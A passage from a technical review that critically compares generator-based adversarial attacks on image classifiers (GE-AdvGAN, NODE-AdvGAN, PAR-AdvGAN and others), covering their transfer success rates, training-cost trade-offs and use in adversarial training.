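It is unclear, however, how large CAG's perturbations are. Phan and colleagues set the L2 norm to 0.1 on both datasets. On the usual 0-to-1 scale, spreading that over a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photograph would change each value by about 0.07 of a brightness level, and rounding would erase the change. They must be using some other scale, which makes the success rates hard to compare with those of other studies.

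The activation maps have also had mixed results. They are supposed to help against defences such as pixel deflection, which swaps pixels with their neighbours, mainly outside the important parts of the picture. But CAG did worse against this defence than an iterative version of FGSM. The three classifiers used in training labelled 27.6% of CAG's images correctly, compared with 14.8% of the iterative attack's. CAG did better than the iterative attack against the other three defences, which resize and pad the image, reduce its colour depth or compress it as a JPEG.

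### Editing the gradient

A generator trained on one classifier's gradient can learn to exploit quirks that no other classifier shares. LTP and related methods address this by disrupting a middle layer of the classifier. *GE-AdvGAN* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps AdvGAN's networks and replaces part of the gradient.

The gradient of the attack loss with respect to the generator's weights W is a product of two factors:

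∂L_adv/∂W = ∂L_adv/∂x′ · ∂G(x)/∂W

The first factor contains the direction in which each pixel should change. The second contains the effect of each weight on the pixels. GE-AdvGAN leaves the second factor alone and computes a new first factor in four steps:

1. Add random noise to the altered image x′.
2. Use the discrete cosine transform to rewrite the result as a sum of wave patterns, from smooth shading to fine detail. Multiply the strength of each pattern by a random number that averages 1, then convert the patterns back into an image.
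3. Repeat this to get N distorted copies, compute the pixel gradient of the loss for each, and average the gradients.
4. Keep only the signs of the average and reverse them.

In symbols, with xᵢ for the distorted copies and y for the true label:

g = −sign((1/N) Σ ∂L(xᵢ, y)/∂xᵢ)

The minus sign is needed because the attack should raise the loss for the true label, while gradient descent adjusts the generator's weights to lower the training objective.

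Suppose the ordinary gradient for one pixel is 0.6, so brightening the pixel would raise the loss on the original image. On three distorted copies, the gradients are 0.1, −0.4 and −0.3. Their average is −0.2, so brightening the pixel would lower the loss on average across the copies. Therefore g is +1, and the update moves the generator towards darkening the pixel.

Zhu and colleagues justify the frequency step by citing earlier work showing that classifiers differ in their sensitivity to coarse and fine patterns, even when trained on the same data. Randomly strengthening and weakening these patterns should therefore imitate using several surrogates. This is plausible, but the edit also has a side effect unrelated to frequencies. The sign function gives nearly every pixel an attack gradient of size 1, however small the original gradient was. Unlike AdvGAN's margin loss, the edited gradient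 can keep strengthening the attack on an image that already fools the classifier, which might improve transfer by itself. Only gains over a version that takes the sign of the ordinary gradient can be attributed to the frequency step.

Zhu and colleagues report that their images transfer better and take less time to make than those from attacks that compute gradients for every image. *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with GE-AdvGAN+* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) develops gradient editing into a more general framework.

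### A generator made of small steps

Xie, Wu and He (2024), in *NODE-AdvGAN*, keep AdvGAN's three losses and replace its generator. Their model is PGD, which changes an image gradually and can correct itself on the way. They describe the image's path from original to adversarial with a differential equation, an equation for how fast something is changing:

dh/dt = F(h, t), with h(0) = x and h(T) = x′

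Here h is the image at time t, and F is a network with six convolutional layers. The program solves the equation in small steps of the form h ← h + Δt · F(h, t). The experiments use five steps and a T of 0.05, so Δt is 0.01.

Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, and F outputs 2, 2, 1, 0 and −1 for it at the five steps. The pixel moves to 0.52, 0.54, 0.55, 0.55 and finally 0.54. The last step reverses part of the change, as PGD might, but without computing a gradient of the classifier.

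A second version, NODE-AdvGAN-T, changes only the perturbation limit used in training. The generator trains with a limit of 10 out of 255, and the attacker uses it with a limit of 15. If the generator outputs 14 for a pixel, clipping reduces this to 10 during training but leaves it at 14 in the attack. Xie and colleagues suggest that the tighter limit makes the generator learn patterns that affect many classifiers, and that these patterns become more effective under the higher limit.

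The table shows untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16 as the surrogate. The budget is 15 out of 255, nearly twice the usual one. MI-FGSM is an iterative version of FGSM that carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps:

| Tested on | MI-FGSM | AdvGAN | NODE-AdvGAN | NODE-AdvGAN-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 71.44% | 92.61% | 93.78% | 95.55% |
| ResNet-18 | 57.62% | 46.25% | 52.61% | 76.97% |
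| ResNet-34 | 57.67% | 45.58% | 45.59% | 71.15% |
| DenseNet-121 | 51.97% | 34.68% | 40.60% | 65.90% |
| DenseNet-169 | 52.22% | 35.70% | 35.93% | 62.48% |

The new generator adds between 0.01 and 6.4 points to AdvGAN's rates. The lower training limit adds another 24 to 27 points on the four classifiers that aren't from the VGG family. So in this test, the lower limit matters far more than the differential equation.

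Xie and colleagues chose the limit of 10 by trying 15 values and testing the images on VGG-19, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-169. The table also includes those three classifiers, which gives NODE-AdvGAN-T an unfair advantage on them. But the gains on ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 are just as large, so the choice seems to carry over to other classifiers. A more serious problem is that the lower limit also improved transfer for plain AdvGAN, and the main tables don't include an AdvGAN trained with it. Lowering the limit in the original system might therefore close some of NODE-AdvGAN-T's lead.

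The new generator looks more useful in targeted attacks. With DenseNet-121 as both surrogate and target, NODE-AdvGAN's average success rate over the ten target classes was 96.9%, compared with 85.5% for AdvGAN. When Xie and colleagues tested the same images on ResNet-18, the averages were 82.1% and 65.0%. But AdvGAN's rate on ResNet-18 ranged from 9.2% for one target class to 92.5% for another. A few of its ten generators may have trained badly, and it would take several runs per class to tell.

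NODE-AdvGAN's targeted perturbations were also smaller. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises as the average squared change to the image falls, was 27.8 decibels, compared with 25.3 for AdvGAN, so the average squared change was about 44% smaller. Using several steps may therefore help as much by making the noise less visible as by improving transfer.

NODE-AdvGAN does not always beat gradient-based attacks, although Xie and colleagues say it does so consistently. With ResNet-34 as both surrogate and target, NI-FGSM, another iterative attack with momentum, fooled the classifier on 97.5% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 89.4% for NODE-AdvGAN.

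Anyone rebuilding AdvGAN has to find the loss weights α and β by trial and error. Xie and colleagues tried five values for each, from 0.0001 to 1, and settled on 0.01 for both because it gave the best average of success rate and structural similarity.

### Running the generator more than once

NODE-AdvGAN's steps all take place inside the generator. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PAR-AdvGAN*, run the whole generator repeatedly and add a new perturbation each time. (They are not the group behind BIA.) The generator receives two images, the current version and the original x₀. The first two steps are:

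x₁ = clip(x₀ + G(x₀, x₀))

x₂ = clip(x₁ + G(x₁, x₀))

In the first step, both inputs are the original image. In the second, the generator can compare the two images and account for the changes it has already made.

Two losses limit the perturbation. L_p is the length of the newest addition, and L_d is the total distance from the original:

L_p = ‖G(xₜ₋₁, x₀)‖₂

L_d = ‖xₜ − x₀‖₂

Suppose an image has two pixels, both 0.50, and the first addition is (0.03, 0.04). The new image is (0.53, 0.54), and both losses are 0.05. If the second addition is the same, L_p is still 0.05 but L_d rises to 0.10. If the second addition is (0.03, −0.04) instead, the image becomes (0.56, 0.50), so L_p is again 0.05 but L_d is only 0.06. Without L_d, the generator could move the image far from the original through a series of small additions.

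The generator's full loss adds a squared realism term from the discriminator and the negative cross-entropy for the true label, so the attack is untargeted. Training runs ten steps per batch and updates both networks after each step.

Zhang and colleagues motivate the design by observing that AdvGAN's perturbations grow quickly when it runs again on its own output. This is true but a little unfair, since Xiao and colleagues designed AdvGAN to run once. In a single run, the hinge loss on G(x) already limits the distance from the original image.

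The tests use the 1,000 photographs of the ImageNet-compatible set. The table gives average success rates on seven or eight classifiers other than the surrogate, at three rising levels of perturbation:

| Surrogate | AdvGAN | PAR-AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 31.04 / 57.95 / 63.80% | 55.58 / 66.51 / 72.84% |
| Inception-v4 | 35.52 / 57.42 / 49.44% | 47.44 / 59.24 / 63.71% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 32.86 / 39.41 / 73.72% | 52.21 / 55.51 / 57.21% |
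| ResNet-50 | 22.83 / 27.66 / 17.30% | 48.20 / 55.64 / 63.81% |
| ViT-B/16 | 66.86 / 68.70 / 77.46% | 73.38 / 78.56 / 81.63% |

PAR-AdvGAN leads in 14 of the 15 comparisons, often by a wide margin, but the settings in the appendix make it doubtful that the repeated steps are the reason. Zhang and colleagues ran PAR-AdvGAN's generator once at the lowest level, twice at the next and three times at the highest. Both methods therefore made a single pass at the lowest level, yet PAR-AdvGAN was already 24.5 points ahead from Inception-v3. That gap must come from the training or the settings. One candidate is the per-pixel limit, which was 16 for PAR-AdvGAN and 10 for AdvGAN. The levels seem to measure the average change per pixel value, so two attacks at the same level can have very different limits.

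The second pass raised PAR-AdvGAN's average from Inception-v3 by another 10.9 points, and the third raised it by 6.3 more. The average change also grew, from 8.3 brightness levels to 9.3 and then 10.0, so some of that gain may come from larger perturbations.

AdvGAN's results look too erratic for a reliable baseline. With Inception-v4 as the source model, its average success rate falls by 8 points between the second and third levels, although the average perturbation grows. The perturbation limit fell from 18 to 14, and clipping the same outputs more tightly couldn't have made the average perturbation larger, so the two results probably come from separately trained generators, one of which turned out worse. With ResNet-50 as the source, the average success rate drops from 27.66% to 17.30%. Repeated training runs would show how much of PAR-AdvGAN's lead is due to AdvGAN generators that happened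 to train poorly.

The one comparison that AdvGAN wins, from Inception-ResNet-v2 at the highest level, isn't fair either, because AdvGAN's limit was 28 and PAR-AdvGAN's was 20. The appendix also lists perturbation sizes for AdvGAN that match FGSM's to four decimal places at all three levels, even though the two attacks had different limits. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the real size of AdvGAN's perturbations in that test is unknown.

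The ViT-B/16 results contain a similar problem. At the lowest level, AdvGAN and DI-FGSM, which randomly resizes the image before computing each gradient, have identical figures for the perturbation and for all eight classifiers. These figures fit DI-FGSM's other results better, since including them makes its rates rise fairly smoothly with the perturbation. AdvGAN's true score at that level may be missing from the table.

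Zhang and colleagues trained the generators for 60 passes through the data but mention only the 1,000 images used for testing. If they also trained the generators on those images, the results show how well the adversarial images transfer to new classifiers, but not how well the generators handle new images.

PAR-AdvGAN's lead over attacks that compute each perturbation separately depends on the surrogate. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, at the highest level, PAR-AdvGAN had an average success rate of 72.84%, compared with 42.94% for SINI-FGSM, the best of the seven gradient-based attacks. With Inception-ResNet-v2, the two methods tied at 57.21%. In that second test, PAR-AdvGAN succeeded on 19% to 36% of images against the three adversarially trained classifiers, while TI-FGSM, which smooths the gradient to approximate averaging over slightly shifted copies of the image, succeeded on 41%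 to 49%.

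## When is a trained generator better than computing each perturbation separately?

A generator makes sense when the attacker needs a lot of images, needs them in real time, or will lose access to the classifier. The number of images needed to justify the training depends on the attack the generator replaces, and ranges from a few hundred for slow optimisation to tens of millions for FGSM. In a 2026 benchmark, the best generator's images transfer better than those from nearly all attacks that compute each perturbation separately, but the strongest of these attacks does much better than the generator.

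### Recovering the cost of training

Xiao and colleagues timed three methods making 1,000 adversarial images. AdvGAN took less than 0.01 seconds, FGSM 0.06 seconds, and an optimisation attack more than three hours. They mention that AdvGAN also needs time to train its generator, but don't say how much.

The generator pays for itself after N images, where

N = T / (s − g)

A trained generator saves time overall once the total time it saves on individual images exceeds its training time. Suppose training takes an hour. The optimisation attack takes at least 10.8 seconds per image, so the generator takes less time overall after about 330 images. FGSM takes only 0.00006 seconds per image, so the generator would need roughly 60 million images to make up its training time, a thousand times the size of MNIST's training set.

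More recent timings come from Zhang and colleagues, who built PAR-AdvGAN, the version that can run its generator several times per image. Their generator made 335.5 images a second, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The last column again assumes an hour of training:

| Separate attack | Images per second | Images needed to recover one hour |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 176.5 | 1.3 million |
| MI-FGSM | 42.7 | 176,000 |
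| DI-FGSM | 10.8 | 40,000 |
| SINI-FGSM | 8.6 | 32,000 |
| PGD | 5.5 | 20,000 |

The one-hour training time is an assumption, because Zhang and colleagues don't report one either, but their settings allow a rough check. If they trained on the 1,000 test photographs, 60 passes with ten steps each make 600,000 generator steps, counting each image separately. Each step needs a gradient from the classifier, as an FGSM image does. At FGSM's speed, this would take 57 minutes, not counting the generator's and discriminator's own computation. An hour is therefore plausible but probably a little low, and a larger training set would take longer.

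The PGD figure also depends on how many steps PGD takes. PGD ran 32 times slower than FGSM, which computes one gradient per image, so it probably took 30 to 40 steps. A ten-step version would make about 18 images a second, and the generator would then have to make about 67,000 images to make up for its training time.

It is also unclear how many times PAR-AdvGAN's generator ran per image in the speed test. If 335.5 images a second is the speed for one pass, three passes would reduce it to about 112. The comparison with PGD would hardly change, but the generator would be slower than FGSM, so using it instead of FGSM would never make up for the time spent training it.

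A bigger classifier may only slightly reduce the number of images needed before a generator saves time overall, because it slows the generator's training as well as PGD. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, PGD slows to 2.1 images a second, while the trained generator still makes 332.8 because it no longer uses the classifier. If training still took an hour, the number of images needed would fall from the original 20,000 to 7,600. But training uses the classifier's gradients, and each takes 2.3 times as long to compute on this network as on Inception-v3. If training slowed by the same factor, the number would be about 17,600.

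Some generator attacks require much more training. Nakka and Alahi, who attack single channels of a classifier's layer, spent 128 hours training candidate generators before training the final ones. At the time saved per image in the PGD comparison, an attacker would have to generate about 2.6 million images to make up those hours, though this is only a rough estimate because their hardware was different. An attacker who needs a separate generator for each target label or perturbation budget has to make up the training time for each one, and has to start again if the classifier changes so much that the old images no longer work.

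Total time matters less if each image has a deadline. PGD, at 5.5 images a second, can't keep up with a camera that records 30 frames a second, however few frames the attacker needs. The generator can keep up, but so can FGSM and MI-FGSM, provided the attacker still has a classifier to compute gradients on. A generator like AdvGAN's doesn't need a classifier after training, which may matter more than its speed to an attacker who has only temporary access to one.

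### The 2026 transfer benchmark

An attacker who can't reach the target classifier needs images that transfer, and a fast generator is of little use if its images don't. Wang and colleagues tested about a hundred untargeted attacks on the same 1,000 photographs, with a budget of 16 out of 255 and ResNet-50 as the default surrogate. They measured success on 13 systems:

- four convolutional networks, including ResNet-50 itself
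- four vision transformers
- five defences, of which one is an adversarially trained classifier, one takes a vote over noisy copies of the image (randomised smoothing), and three try to clean the image first

The benchmark's generator category includes LTP, which trains its generator to disrupt a middle layer, and GE-AdvGAN, which edits the gradient used in training. It also includes the generator of Naseer and colleagues (2019), called CDA in LTP's tests. This generator is "cross-domain" because it can train on one kind of image, such as paintings or cartoons, and then attack photographs.

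CDA trains its generator with a relativistic loss, which subtracts the classifier's logits for the original image from those for the altered one and calculates cross-entropy on the differences. Suppose a classifier with only two classes, "3" and "8", gives an unaltered image of a 3 logits of 5.0 and 1.0. At the start of training the perturbation is tiny, so the altered image has nearly the same logits. Ordinary cross-entropy gives the logit for "3" a gradient of size 0.018, because the classifier assigns "3" a probability of 98%. The relativistic loss gives a gradient of size 0.5, because both logit differences are about zero, which corresponds to probabilities of 50% each. The generator therefore learns much more from confidently classified images than it would with ordinary cross-entropy.

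DiffAttack also uses a generative model, in this case a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step. The attack encodes a photograph in the model's latent space and adjusts the code until the decoded image fools the surrogate. Another term in the loss keeps the diffusion model's attention maps close to those of the original, to preserve the photograph's layout. The attacker can use an existing diffusion model instead of training a generator, but must run a new search for every image, so DiffAttack lacks AdvGAN's speed advantage.

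The table compares these methods with MI-FGSM, the iterative attack with momentum, and two other attacks that compute gradients for each image. BFA disrupts a middle layer's features, giving more weight to those that other classifiers are likely to share. OPS computes gradients through many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the input. The group averages leave out ResNet-50, but the overall average includes it:

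| Attack | Three other convolutional networks | Four transformers | Five defences | All 13 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 99.0% | 78.9% | 52.7% | 75.07% |
| CDA | 97.8% | 60.8% | 54.3% | 69.64% |
| GE-AdvGAN | 86.7% | 23.8% | 51.2% | 52.24% |
| DiffAttack | 49.9% | 41.7% | 43.6% | 48.19% |
| MI-FGSM | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% | 38.3% |
| BFA | 90.4% | 73.5% | 52.3% | 71.6% |
| OPS | 98.7% | 94.8% | 82.0% | 91.2% |

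(BFA's 13 published results average 71.1%, so the 71.6% may contain a small error.)

Only five attacks outside the generator category have a higher overall average than LTP. OPS beats LTP by 16 points, mostly because it does better on transformers and defences. Generators would look far superior if compared only with MI-FGSM and far inferior if compared only with OPS.

Wang and colleagues warn that comparing categories directly may mislead, because an attacker can combine methods from several of them. BFA, for instance, uses a feature loss together with MI-FGSM's momentum. LTP combines a feature loss with a generator, so its lead over MI-FGSM could come from either. BFA has no generator but comes within a few points of LTP, which suggests that the loss accounts for much of that lead. A proper test would use the same feature loss, layer and surrogate in attacks with and without a generator.

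The generator methods may also have used different surrogates. GE-AdvGAN fooled ResNet-50 on 68.1% of images and VGG-16 on 90.1%, which would be odd if it had been trained against ResNet-50, since attacks usually do best on their own surrogate. If it was trained against another network, its 52.24% is hard to compare with results from attacks that used ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

The comparison also leaves out computation. Wang and colleagues note that many recent attacks transfer well because they calculate gradients over many copies of each image, and they ask researchers to report the extra computation. An attack that takes ten steps and averages 20 gradients at each would need 200 gradients per image, or 1.1 seconds at the FGSM speed measured for PAR-AdvGAN's tests. A generator that took an hour to train would make up its training time after about 3,200 images. Generators may therefore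 have the largest speed advantage over the attacks that transfer best, and an attacker with many images might accept LTP's lower success rate in exchange for that speed.

### How much of the 40% is ordinary error?

On the adversarially trained classifier, most untargeted attacks in the benchmark score close to 40%. The generators LTP, CDA and GE-AdvGAN reach 41.1%, 42.1% and 41.2%. Plain iterative FGSM, which transfers poorly to almost every other classifier, still reaches 39.7%.

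Wang and colleagues count every wrong label as a success, including labels that were already wrong before the attack. They don't report the classifier's error rate on unaltered photographs, but it is unlikely to be much above 38.4%, the lowest score among the attacks in the generator category, because an attack would rarely correct many mistakes. The attacks are very different but score almost the same, which suggests that most of the 40% is error the classifier makes without any attack.

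If the classifier mislabels 38% of unaltered photographs, LTP raises its error rate by only 3.1 points, to 41.1%, so LTP fools it on 5% of the images it would otherwise get right. OPS, which raises the error rate to 60.9%, would fool it on 37% of them.

The pattern is similar for randomised smoothing, where the plain iterative attack scores 26.2% and LTP 29.4%. But LTP fools one of the image-cleaning defences, a denoiser called HGD, on 97.3% of images, compared with 5.9% for the plain iterative attack. LTP's average of 52.7% across the five defences therefore includes near-total success against one and very little effect on two others.

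GE-AdvGAN has a success rate of 45.3% against DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model. LTP's rate is 26.0%, so it isn't the best choice against every defence, even though it has the best overall average.

### Targeted attacks

Making an unseen classifier output one particular wrong label is much harder. Wang and colleagues tested TTP (2021), M3D (2023) and AIM (2025), three generators designed mainly for this.

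TTP builds on CDA. Its generator learns to alter photographs so that the surrogate's output for them resembles the surrogate's output for real images of the target class. During training, TTP also alters transformed copies of each photograph, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one exact view. Another loss term compares how images relate to their neighbours, so that the altered images match the structure of the target class as well as its average output.

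M3D addresses the problem that a generator may exploit the quirks of one surrogate. It trains against two classifiers and penalises the generator when they disagree about an altered image. The two classifiers train to disagree as much as possible, and the generator has to find perturbations that give both of them the target label anyway. The idea is that such perturbations should also work on an unknown third classifier. (The benchmark calls these two networks discriminators, but they don't judge whether an image looks real, as AdvGAN's does.)

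AIM gives its generator both the photograph to be altered and a second image associated with the target label. It averaged 23.2% over the 13 systems, compared with 46.8% for M3D and 29.9% for TTP. The best attack that computes each perturbation separately, L2T, learns which image transformations to use at each step and reached 56.6%. On the eight undefended classifiers alone, L2T averaged 80%, M3D 65%, TTP 41% and AIM 34%.

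Against the adversarially trained classifier, targeted attacks with M3D, TTP and L2T each succeeded on 0.2% of images, and AIM succeeded on 0.1%. The classifier's ordinary mistakes seldom produce the chosen target label, so they no longer inflate the success rate much. OPS is an odd exception, with a targeted success rate of 45.2% on this classifier but only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16. The 45.2% figure looks more like an untargeted rate and may be a mistake.

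Generators have a larger speed advantage for targeted attacks, because the benchmark's separate attacks take 300 steps per image instead of ten. Again assuming one gradient per step at the FGSM speed from the PAR-AdvGAN tests, each image takes about 1.7 seconds. A generator that takes an hour to train would therefore save time overall after roughly 2,100 images. If each target label needs its own generator, the attacker would need that many images per label to save time.

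### Generators in adversarial training

Xiao and colleagues hoped that AdvGAN would speed up adversarial training and make the resulting classifiers more robust, but they didn't train a classifier on AdvGAN's images to test this.

A generator can save less computation in adversarial training than you would expect from the attack timings, because the classifier keeps changing. A generator that fools the classifier at one point may fail a few hundred updates later, so it has to keep training too. Each generator update needs a gradient through the current classifier to the pixels, and FGSM needs the same gradient.

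Training a classifier on one batch of adversarial images takes eight gradients with seven-step PGD, seven to make the images and one to update the classifier. With a generator that updates once per batch, it takes two, plus the generator's own computation. This could be little more than a quarter of the computation PGD training needs. But FGSM training also takes two gradients per batch and has no generator to run. A generator can therefore save time over FGSM only if it skips some updates, and then its perturbations may become outdated.

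Generators might also improve adversarial training. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) gives the main argument for this: multi-step gradient attacks tend to lack diversity, and a classifier that always sees similar perturbations may learn to resist only those. But generators can have the same problem. Nakka and Alahi found that LTP and BIA add nearly the same pattern to every image, and a classifier could learn to ignore that pattern without becoming robust to others.

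*Generative Adversarial Trainer* (Lee, Han and Lee, 2017), which predates AdvGAN, alternates between training a generator and a classifier. The generator learns to produce perturbations that fool the classifier, and the classifier learns to label both the original and the altered images correctly. But the generator needs the classifier's gradient for each image as an input. It therefore lacks AdvGAN's advantage over FGSM, which is that a trained AdvGAN generator can perturb an image without computing a gradient.

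*Rob-GAN* (Liu and Hsieh, 2019) uses its generator to create entirely new images, while a separate gradient attack perturbs the real ones. A single network has to detect the generated images and classify the perturbed ones correctly. Liu and Hsieh report that this made the classifier more robust than ordinary adversarial training did. The result doesn't support replacing PGD with a generator, because Rob-GAN still computes each perturbation separately.

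The GAN in *GanDef* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2019) doesn't replace the attack either. It sets up a contest that influences which features the classifier learns. The trained classifier was about as accurate under white-box attacks as classifiers trained with the best adversarial training methods of the time. A variant, GanDef-Comb, had the highest overall accuracy when more than 41.7% of the inputs were adversarial. Another method did better below that share, so GanDef-Comb seems to trade some accuracy on ordinary images for robustness.

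Generative models have since proved more clearly useful in adversarial training as a source of extra images. The classifier with the best robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard was trained with 300 million synthetic images. This use differs from the one Xiao and colleagues had in mind for AdvGAN. Adversarial training still has to find a perturbation for each image it uses, so adding images increases the need for an attack that takes little compute.
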